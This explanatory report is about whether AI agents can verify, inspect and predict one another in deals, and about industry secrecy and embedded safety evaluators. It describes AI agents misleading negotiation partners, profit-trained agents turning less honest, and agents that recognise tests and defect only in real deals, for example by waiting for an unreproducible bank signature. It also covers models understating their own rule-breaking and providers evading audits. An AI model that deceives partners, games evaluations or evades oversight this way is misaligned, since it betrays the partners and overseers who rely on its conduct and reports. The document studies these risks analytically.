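| **GPT-5.5** | 44% | 59% | 56% | 67% |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 40% | 58% | 60% | 64% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that every model did better when its opponent knew its limit, the opposite of what game theory predicts. The better-informed agent made concessions towards the less-informed agent's ambitious offers. The informed agents did try to mislead, but they weren't good at using what they knew to get a better price. Another model rated their honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness.

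This weakness may not last. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to maximise profit, they became stronger bargainers and less honest. Training both sides together made them bargain aggressively, which favoured the seller and reduced the total gains.

Erdogan and colleagues tested what happens when both sides learn more about each other. They ran ten models in three kinds of market and compared full disclosure of everyone's valuations with coarser information. In bargaining over one item, models given the coarser information learned only that a profitable deal existed. Each negotiation was scored from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal split, with a 90–10 split scoring 0.36. With six messages allowed, full disclosure raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but cut Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17.

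Full disclosure did more damage in auctions where three buyers and three sellers each named one price and could not negotiate. Agents that knew one another's exact values and costs demanded better prices, so many buyers bid less than sellers asked and profitable trades didn't happen. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved about 94% of the possible gains when they knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, but 64% when they knew the exact figures.

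The effect also varied when two agents exchanged several kinds of goods. When agents learned the other side's exact values instead of its preference ranking, total gains rose from 72% to 86% of the maximum for Claude Sonnet 5 but fell from 98% to 91% for GPT-6 Sol. With full disclosure, GPT-6 Sol and some other models made more counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total. A ranking was often enough for these models to find a good trade, and the exact values mainly helped them claim a larger share.

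### Can language models be unpredictable when it pays?

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might seem well suited to matching pennies. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three models with public weights on a version with unequal prizes. In the table, the matcher's prize comes first, and Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8.

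| | Mismatcher plays left | Mismatcher plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher plays top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Matcher plays bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, the matcher plays top exactly half the time, whatever k is, and the mismatcher plays left with probability 1/k. A larger k makes top more tempting to the matcher, but if the matcher played top more than half the time, the mismatcher would do best to play right every time.

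All six models were highly predictable when they could reason before answering. As the matcher with k at 8, they played top between 95% and 99.7% of the time, compared with 96% for people in an earlier experiment. With k at 2, the models nearly always picked whichever action the prompt listed first. They played top about half the time overall only because Foster varied the order of the actions.

The models often worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action instead of randomizing. Foster read 48 such replies from Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. In one, Gemma 4 wrote that it would flip a coin in equilibrium, but then chose top, giving as its reason that it had to pick something.

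Foster also told the models what odds to use, with no opponent, to test whether they could follow odds without having to choose them. When the odds were unequal, models that reasoned first almost always picked the likelier action. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so every time, and GPT-6 Luna picked the less likely action in 6 of 960 replies.

Showing the models their previous choices brought their totals closer to the requested odds, but the order of their choices remained easy to predict. When asked to make ten choices at even odds, Gemma 4 picked each action exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences. Ten flips of a fair coin split evenly only about a quarter of the time. Five of the six models switched actions between consecutive choices at least 80% of the time, so an opponent could usually guess the next choice from the last.

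Foster then gave the models a tool that returns a random number. When told the odds, every model had an average error of three percentage points or less. In the game, however, the models had to decide whether to use the tool. Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in nearly every decision and came close to equilibrium play. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions when k was 4 or 8. Even with the tool available, an opponent that had studied a model's past choices could earn 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Foster found no clear gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna.

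A tool that supplies random numbers from outside the model could also protect it from an opponent that has its weights. The opponent could run a copy to learn how the model responds to each possible number, but it couldn't learn which number the tool will return. A model that doesn't use the tool lacks this protection, and because many people use the same models, an opponent can practise on one copy and exploit another. Where the right odds are known in advance, Foster suggests giving the model both the odds and the tool.

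## Can an AI check that the code or weights it is shown are the ones that will act?

When an agent lets a partner read its code or weights, the partner has to check that they are the ones that will run, and also work out from them what the agent will do. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the other. A supplier could hand over its sales agent's real weights, which nobody can interpret, or a clear program for dealing honestly that it never runs.

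The supplier can start by publishing a hash of the weights, a short string computed from the whole file. Nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash, so publishing it commits the supplier to one file. But it doesn't show which file the supplier's computers are running.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can produce evidence of what they are running. They keep the program in a trusted execution environment, an area of encrypted memory that the computer's operator cannot read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on Intel and NVIDIA chips. At launch, the hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote party can then check the signature and compare the measurement with the expected value.

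This need not slow a language model much. On Blackwell GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found a slowdown of about 1–3% with well-configured software, but 30–40% with some standard settings. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured 4–8% on the older H100.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for a vendor, assumed the protection works. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an attack, TEE.fail, that defeats the latest protections from all three chipmakers. The attacker needs control of the operating system and about three minutes to place a small device between a memory chip and its slot. Researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract the keys that sign attestations. They could then run GPU work outside the protected area and still pass NVIDIA's check.

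Chipmakers designed these environments to protect customers from whoever operates the computer. When one agent checks another, the operator may be the owner of the agent being checked, who can have unlimited, unsupervised physical access to the machine. Attestation is therefore better evidence if the hardware is in a building that neither agent's owner controls.

Agents that trust no chipmaker could try a timing test. Suppose Alice knows exactly how Carol's processor is supposed to work. She sends a program that takes ten seconds to return a secret on that processor, and at least twenty on any machine simulating it. If the secret comes back after 10.5 seconds, the program probably ran on that processor. But Carol could pass by using a faster chip that Alice doesn't know about, and the test doesn't show what Carol's other machines are doing.

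### Proving that a model produced a reply

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a scheme in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Roughly, the provider also commits to the intermediate values of the calculation, and random challenges test whether they satisfy the equations that define the model. A false calculation almost certainly fails, and the checker needs neither the weights nor the computing power to run the model.

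Such proofs need exact arithmetic, but ordinary language models round slightly differently on different hardware. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore converts the model to one that calculates only with whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version. On one text collection, the converted model's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time, so a partner trying to predict the agent must study the converted model.

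The table compares Sable with Anthropic's FlashProve. The FlashProve figures come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion active |
| **Proving speed on one GPU** | about 44 tokens a second | about 110 tokens a second |
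| **Cost compared with running the model** | 41–50 times | 72–94 times |
| **Size of proof** | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| **Time to check** | 19 seconds | 17–21 seconds |
| **Hides the weights** | no | yes |

The cost ratios use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. Both systems would be expensive to use on every chatbot reply but affordable for a single important decision. For example, Sable's proof of a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, which is trivial for a fund allocating $10,000.

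The proofs also differ in what they cover. Solberg notes that FlashProve checks only one token by default, doesn't check random sampling, and accepts a truncated reply as complete. Sable covers every token, the stopping rule and any random choices, but anyone who collected about 19,000 of its proofs could reconstruct the weights. Anthropic's team used Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is secure, but Pogorelec reports that this doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

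A proof of this kind concerns a calculation that has already happened. If two agents act at the same moment, each learns of the other's defection only afterwards. To prevent the defection, something must delay the action until the proof arrives.

### Cheaper checks and the single decisive reply

Several methods reduce the computation needed by checking only part of the work. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values but reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, compared with 388 seconds for an older system's full proof. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider instead gives proofs for a small random subset of its replies.

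*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which is separate from Anthropic's project, checks random samples of the calculation behind each reply, so the provider can run its model normally, without converting it to whole numbers. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song accepts this because the system targets providers that cheat to save money, and cheating saves money only when done on a large scale.

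An agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma may need to cheat only once, by changing "cooperate" to "defect". If a provider handles 10,000 requests and cheats on one, an audit of 100 random requests has a 1% chance of finding it. Sampling is useful against a partner that cheats routinely, but before a single large deal, a full proof of the decision would be better.

Statistical tests require even fewer computing resources. *TOPLOC* records a fingerprint of a model's internal values as the model writes, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker with the same weights and prompt can recompute the values and compare them with the fingerprint. In the paper's experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. Song's objection that customers of closed models don't have the weights doesn't apply to an agent whose partner has handed them over.

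Other tests use only the replies. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) sends each prompt to the service once and ranks the reply against replies from a trusted copy of the model. If the two models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. A provider can evade such tests by switching models only some of the time, or by serving the real model whenever it recognises a test. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) concludes that checks based only on outputs are often not robust against realistic substitution.

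### The prompt, the memory and the owner

An agent's decisions depend on its instructions as well as its model, so identifying the model isn't enough to identify the agent. Sable's proof covers the full text the model read, so the checker will reject it if that text included an instruction the checker wasn't shown. This requires the checker to see the instructions. Song's system can keep them secret and show that they match an earlier commitment, but then the checker knows only that they haven't changed, not what they are.

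An agent's choices also depend on notes from earlier tasks and on tools. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs for language models cover only a single run of the model, and that a dishonest provider could also invent the results of the agent's tool calls. If Fund 1's owner gives its AI manager a false report that Fund 2 has already spent its money on street cleaning, the manager may withhold its own climate donation. The proof that the right model made that choice would still be valid.

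An owner can also replace the model after the inspection. A hash will expose the change if the partner insists on a fresh proof when the agent acts. But none of these proofs can rule out that the owner will ignore what the agent decides, or use a second system to act against the partner. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026), which discusses how to verify a pause in AI training, notes that checks on declared computers need to be combined with measures to account for undeclared ones. An agent likewise needs a way to account for copies of its partner that it hasn't been shown.

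### Why weights are hard to read

Even if a partner has perfect evidence that these weights will act, it still has to work out what they will do. A short program like DupocBot has its condition for cooperating written on a particular line, but Qwen2.5-32B has no such line, only about 32 billion weights. Each of its 64 layers contains a block 27,648 units wide, so a single token passes through about 1.8 million of these units. Each unit's contribution depends on the other units and on the text.

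Sable can prove what this model did with one prompt. To predict the model's behavior in general, a partner needs a claim that covers every prompt the model might receive. Its vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, which gives more than 10^51 possible prompts of just ten tokens.

Formal verification is an attempt to prove such general claims without testing each case. In the simplest networks, each unit is either on or off, and the network follows a simple formula once we know which units are on. If 50 units could each be on or off, there are about 10^15 combinations. Verification software rules out most of them by calculating limits on each unit's value.

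In 2017, researchers used this approach on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. By 2022, an annual competition for verification software included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Qwen2.5-32B is about 230 times larger than that classifier. The claim to be proved would also be much harder to state as a formula, because a typical claim about an image classifier is that small changes to one picture won't change its label, while the claim here is that an agent keeps its agreements.

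Interpretability researchers look for parts of a network that people can understand. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular replies. The team got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and explaining the reply to a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. A negotiating partner would need more, because explaining why a model cooperated in one case doesn't rule out that it would defect in another. Researchers have also described ways to hide a behaviour in a model so that full access to the model does not reveal it.

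Marcellino's doubt about proofs from weights therefore applies even to authentic weights. Replacing the weights with a conventional program would help only if the program were simple enough to analyse.

### Why testing a copy may not settle it

A partner that can't interpret an agent's weights could run a copy of the agent on the deal in question. This doesn't require a claim about how the agent responds to every prompt, but it fails if the agent can tell a test from the real deal. Proving that the copy is exact doesn't help, because an exact copy can still act differently when its input reveals that it is being tested.

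Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models often recognise when someone is evaluating them, and warn that this undermines the results if models behave differently in use. Their benchmark measures how well a model separates test transcripts from real ones, and which tests are easiest to spot. A deceptive agent would need to be able to recognise a test, though a model with this ability won't necessarily exploit it.

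Suppose an agent defects only when it believes the deal is real. If it mistakes 1% of tests for reality, 100 independent tests have a 63% chance of exposing it. If it mistakes only 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10%. An agent can lower its risk of exposure by defecting only when it is very sure the deal is real, so a clean record may reflect caution rather than honesty. In a program game, such defection would be an undetectable deviation of the kind that can destroy a cooperative equilibrium.

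The partner could make its tests more realistic, and so more useful, by replaying the exact messages from the negotiation with working copies of the tools. However, the actual deal may contain something the partner can't reproduce, such as a bank's signature on a confirmation, and an agent that waits for that signature before defecting would pass every test.

### Sending a readable program instead

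Each agent could avoid much of this by sending a short negotiator program, instead of its weights, to a computer that neither side controls. The computer would run the two programs against each other and release only the result.

For the two charitable funds, it might go like this.

1. Each fund's AI manager submits a version of DupocBot in which cooperating means giving to the climate.
2. The venue lets the programs read each other but shows neither program to the other manager. The managers' weights and instructions never leave their owners.
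3. Each program finds its proof. The venue announces that both funds should give their $10,000 to the climate, which is worth 40,000 units to each fund.
4. The managers still have the money. If Fund 2 complies, Fund 1 gets 50,000 units by cleaning its own streets. Fund 2 has the same temptation, so both clean their streets and each gets 30,000.

Reading the programs more carefully wouldn't have helped. Fund 1's program could have negotiated in good faith even if its manager planned all along to ignore the result, because that plan didn't have to appear in the program.

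The funds can fix this by depositing their money with the venue before the programs run. The venue then pays it out according to the result, so a manager that changes its mind can't divert it. Both funds have to trust the venue, but they don't have to understand each other's weights. Trusting the venue is easier because its software can be short enough for both managers to read, and attestation from hardware in a third party's building can show that the venue is running that software.

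Each fund's bank could instead accept a transfer only with a proof that the agreed model ordered it after reading the agreed text. The proof would confirm that the model that was shown is the one that ordered the payment, but this option brings back the problem of predicting what that model will decide.

Two AI systems can't deposit their future behavior, such as sharing discoveries or not attacking each other. They could instead promise it and post a bond that the venue confiscates if either breaks the promise. In the funds' case, the bond would have to be worth more than the 10,000 units that a fund gains by cheating. The venue would also have to detect the breach, which is difficult if an agent can act through computers that nobody knows about.

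Defenders of negotiator programs can reasonably argue that nobody would negotiate without expecting the result to hold, but they are assuming that something will enforce it. Banks and courts could enforce agreements between AI systems that work within human institutions. Systems outside those institutions would have to build a venue together and watch each other as they built it, much as Dai proposed for AIs that merge by building a common successor.

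## What keeps rival developers and governments from opening their AI systems to each other?

Attestation and cryptographic proofs can show only what an owner is willing to expose. The most capable AI systems belong to competing companies, some of them in countries that distrust each other. Most of these companies withhold much of what another AI would need to read or simulate their systems.

### What a rival can see today

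A company that wants to know how a competitor's AI agent would behave in a negotiation can pay to use the model behind the agent and read what the developer has published about it. If the developer has released the model's weights, the company can also run its own copy.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| **Replies to the company's own prompts** | yes | yes |
| **Weights** | no | yes |
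| **Written reasoning** | usually a summary | yes |
| **Training data** | a broad description at most | rarely |
| **A particular agent's instructions and memory** | no | no |

The last row is the same for both kinds of model because releasing the weights doesn't reveal what an owner has told its agent. Anthropic publishes the system prompts, or standing instructions, for its own Claude apps. But a firm that builds a purchasing agent on Claude writes its own instructions and has no reason to show suppliers the highest price it will pay.

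A company preparing to negotiate with a closed model can rehearse with it through the model's interface, which is a limited form of simulation. But the model runs on the developer's computers, so if the developer is also the other party, it may be able to watch the rehearsal. It could then change the model or its instructions before the real talks.

Developers usually give competition and safety as their reasons for secrecy. OpenAI cited both in 2023, when it declined to disclose the size, data or training method of GPT-4. In 2024 it hid the full reasoning of its o1 model, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

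### Commercial secrets

A developer can train its own model on the replies of a better one, a technique called distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" (Willison, 2026).

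A model's full reasoning is especially useful for distillation because it contains the steps that led to each answer. A negotiating partner would want to see that reasoning, since it might reveal a plan to defect. A developer that shared the reasoning to reassure a partner would also give that partner good training material.

Showing the weights would give away even more, because anyone who has them can run the model without paying for it. The developer also can't take them back. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

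Contracts also limit how rivals can use each other's models. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms have a similar rule. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken the terms by using Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI to use Claude for benchmarking and safety tests.

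US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that let a competitor's AI read its weights without strict conditions could lose that protection. Companies already sue over secrets that departing employees may have taken. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI engineers to obtain xAI's trade secrets. A judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it described misconduct by the engineers but not by OpenAI, and allowed xAI to revise it.

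The main standards for connecting AI agents let the agents keep their workings private. Google introduced one, Agent2Agent, in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. An agent publishes a card listing its skills and how to contact it, and other agents can then send it tasks, messages and files. The designers made "opaque execution" a principle, which means that agents can work together without sharing their thoughts, plans or tools. An owner can sign the card to show who issued it, but the signature doesn't show which model will act.

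The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, connects a model to outside tools and data. Its designers specified that a tool's provider should not be able to read the model's whole conversation. Two agents could still agree to exchange their code through Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, but they would also need attestation to verify that each agent is running the code it sent.

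### Theft and export rules

Developers also hide weights to protect them from spies and criminals. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal a developer's weights. One defence, which Anthropic began using in 2025, is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. For example, 400 billion weights stored at one byte each take up 400 gigabytes. At one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than four days, which would give security staff time to notice. Letting a rival copy the weights would require an exception to this limit.

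The danger of theft is real and has led to criminal cases. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres, and of economic espionage to benefit China.

A developer that opens its systems to an outside inspector gives thieves another target. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI models, disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

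Governments can forbid access even when a company wants to allow it. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

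The department withdrew the order on June 30. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the department's letter, which confirmed that Anthropic no longer needed a licence even for a "deemed export", meaning the sharing of controlled technology with a foreigner in the country. If the government restricted a model's weights in this way, an American developer would need a licence to let a Chinese engineer read them in California. The June order stopped people from even using the models, which reveals much less than the weights do.

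Simulating a large model also takes advanced chips, and the rules on those have become stricter. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), explained that a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computers abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other places. Even if a Chinese developer obtained an American model's weights, it could have trouble finding enough computers to run the model.

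### Testing a rival's models

Developers have inspected each other's systems to a limited extent. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, using the ordinary programming interfaces with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August.

VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's tests put the models in simulated high-stakes situations, often over long conversations. Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, but had more concerns about some of OpenAI's other models. It argued that developers should discuss such tests with one another because no single team can think of every useful scenario.

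The exercise helped each company predict how the other's models would behave in similar situations. It didn't let either company read the other's weights, and the results may not apply to the newer models both have since released.

In a larger exercise in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the full reasoning that the companies hide from customers. METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies would act against their developers' wishes. It published its findings in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so the companies could learn something about one another without opening their systems to a competitor.

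### Inspectors inside the companies

Outside evaluators have often tested a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before then. One of its examples is an attack that OpenAI's AI agents made much earlier in development on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

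Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving this kind of access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't block their reports but can require them to remove certain categories of information. These include customer data and details of a model's architecture, according to Sizov (2026) in the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

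A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. The table compares their assignments with METR's work at Anthropic.

| | What the evaluators examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require redactions |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI can request redactions |
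| **Transluce at OpenAI** | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| **METR at OpenAI** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | The first phase covers only that run |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

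OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access Transluce has is not comparable to that. Transluce staff can read the full reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. But OpenAI approves which staff take part and decides whether they get more access.

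Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees. None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

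Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Transluce has a similar right and will also report which of its requests for access OpenAI declined.

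With these rights, readers can learn that something is missing, but not what it is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

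A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the missing material. On December 4, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide it. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. A competitor has little chance of seeing evidence that Anthropic will not show to a parliamentary committee in a friendly country.

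### What an inspector's report gives a rival's AI

An inspector's report can at most help another company's AI predict what the inspected system will do. It doesn't let that AI read or simulate the system.

In principle, this could be enough for cooperation, which is worthwhile here if it raises the chance that the other side cooperates by at least one third. Suppose an inspector ran thousands of trial deals and found that a model cooperated with 90% of cooperators and 20% of defectors. If the model behaved the same way in real deals, and could predict its partner's choice as reliably, cooperating with it would be worthwhile even for a partner that hadn't seen any of its weights.

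The inspectors at OpenAI are investigating questions other than whether a model would cooperate with a rival's agent. Apollo, for example, is studying whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. A model could pass all of Apollo's tests by serving its developer faithfully and still defect against a rival's agent because its developer wanted it to.

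Published results also leave out the models a rival may most want to know about. A company could use its strongest internal model to negotiate, but Transluce has agreed not to publish results about such models.

METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it limits information about unreleased models, including which developer is involved, to the researchers working directly on the project (METR, 2026). This restricts what either company could learn about the other's systems through METR. Without such rules, developers would probably not give METR access.

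Anthropic and OpenAI could instead agree on a question for METR to answer about both of their models, such as how often each keeps its side of a deal. METR would report only the answers. This would resemble the secure box that DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed, but with people as the inspectors. Each company would have to trust METR's staff and methods, as well as the access the other company had given METR.

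### Verification between states

States have a stronger reason than companies to hide their systems, because a rival could use what it learns against them in a war. They also have more reason to want inspections, since no court can force another major power to keep an agreement about AI.

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that more than 1,300 people eventually signed. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the resulting systems. They also wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

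Fortune (2026) linked the letter to the long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage. It also reported that some experts want an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, in which each side accepts limits and can check that the other keeps them.

Proposals for such checks mostly concern computing power, because training a leading model requires thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six methods that could back each other up. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers.

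1. Each country declares its large data centres and what they are doing, for example training one model and running another for customers.
2. Monitoring devices record the data that passes between the chips.
3. Inspectors choose some of the recordings at random and repeat the calculations in a secure building that both countries trust. The building releases only whether the results match the declaration, so the weights stay secret.
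4. Other devices measure electricity use to reveal work that the recordings missed.
5. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers help to uncover data centres that a country has not declared.

None of this has a firm timetable. Baker and colleagues thought that states could eventually check compliance with confidence, but some of the devices did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. Verification also has drawbacks even if it works. Supporters of a treaty to postpone superintelligence concede that inspections might leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead.

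A country could pass every one of these inspections without revealing how its AI will behave towards another country's. Suppose inspectors confirm that a training run used 10^26 operations, as declared. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so training a model of 100 billion weights on ten million more tokens takes

6 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^18 operations.

That is less than a ten-millionth of the original run, and it could be enough to make a model that keeps agreements start breaking them. A system designed to detect large training runs would probably miss it. Changing the model's instructions would take no training.

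Nuclear inspectors can count missiles without knowing when a government would fire them, and they need only the count to verify a treaty that limits the number of missiles. A limit on AI training could work the same way. It might slow a dangerous race even if neither country's AI could predict the other's decisions, because the governments would rely on inspections and the threat of retaliation.

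If both countries trusted the secure building to rerun parts of a training calculation without leaking the weights, they might also let it run one country's AI on a situation chosen by the other and release only the decision. This would be a real simulation, and neither side would have to hand over its weights. But the governments would have to agree to answer a far more sensitive question than how many chips they are using, and the AI might still recognise that it was being tested.

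## How well do current language models predict what other models will do?

An AI system that can't see a rival's weights can still try to predict what the rival will do. It may know which model the rival runs on, how that model has behaved before and how other models behave in similar situations. Several recent experiments measure how well AI systems can predict behavior from this kind of knowledge, though few directly concern cooperation.

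### Forecasting one model from the others

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran the broadest of these experiments. They used nine evaluations of behaviours such as lying under pressure, cheating for points and breaking an employer's rules. They tested nine models from six labs, six of them small or mid-sized. They ran the other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with and without step-by-step reasoning and counted each version separately, which made twelve entries in total.

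Each evaluation measures how often a model does something under different conditions. In one, the model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, the user insists that another answer is right, and the researchers count how often the model gives in. Each academic subject is a separate condition. A good forecast identifies the subjects in which the model gives in most often. Blandfort and Pawar score forecasts by their correlation with the measured rates, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. A forecast that is the same for every condition also scores 0.

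Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in on any subject, so its forecast scored 0. After it saw the exact questions, its forecast scored 0.20. A forecast that used only the average rate at which the other models gave in scored 0.37.

The table gives the average correlation over all the evaluations and models.

| Forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
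| The model about itself, with its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 about the model, with the same record | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", with the same items | 0.28 |
| Average of the other models' answers about themselves, with the same items | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

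A rival has no obvious disadvantage in predicting a model's behaviour compared with the model itself. Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of a model's record than the model did, probably because it reads such records better. When the six smaller models each read all six records, their forecasts averaged 0.24 for their own behaviour and 0.25 for the others'.

The figure of 0.35 comes from averaging several answers, which cancels some of their errors, so it does not show that other models know the target better than it knows itself. Without averaging, a model's answers about itself had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with another model's. The models seem to know mostly how AI assistants behave in general.

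The most accurate forecast used the average behaviour of the other models, and it missed the real rate by a mean of 18 percentage points. It also requires measurements of those models under the same conditions, which are unlikely to exist for a new kind of deal.

An agent could instead ask its partner how it will behave, but Blandfort and Pawar found that models give flattering answers. Models that saw only a description estimated rates of harmful behaviour about 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. In an evaluation that tempts models to use a forbidden tool, every model said it never would, which underestimated the actual rate by 42 points on average.

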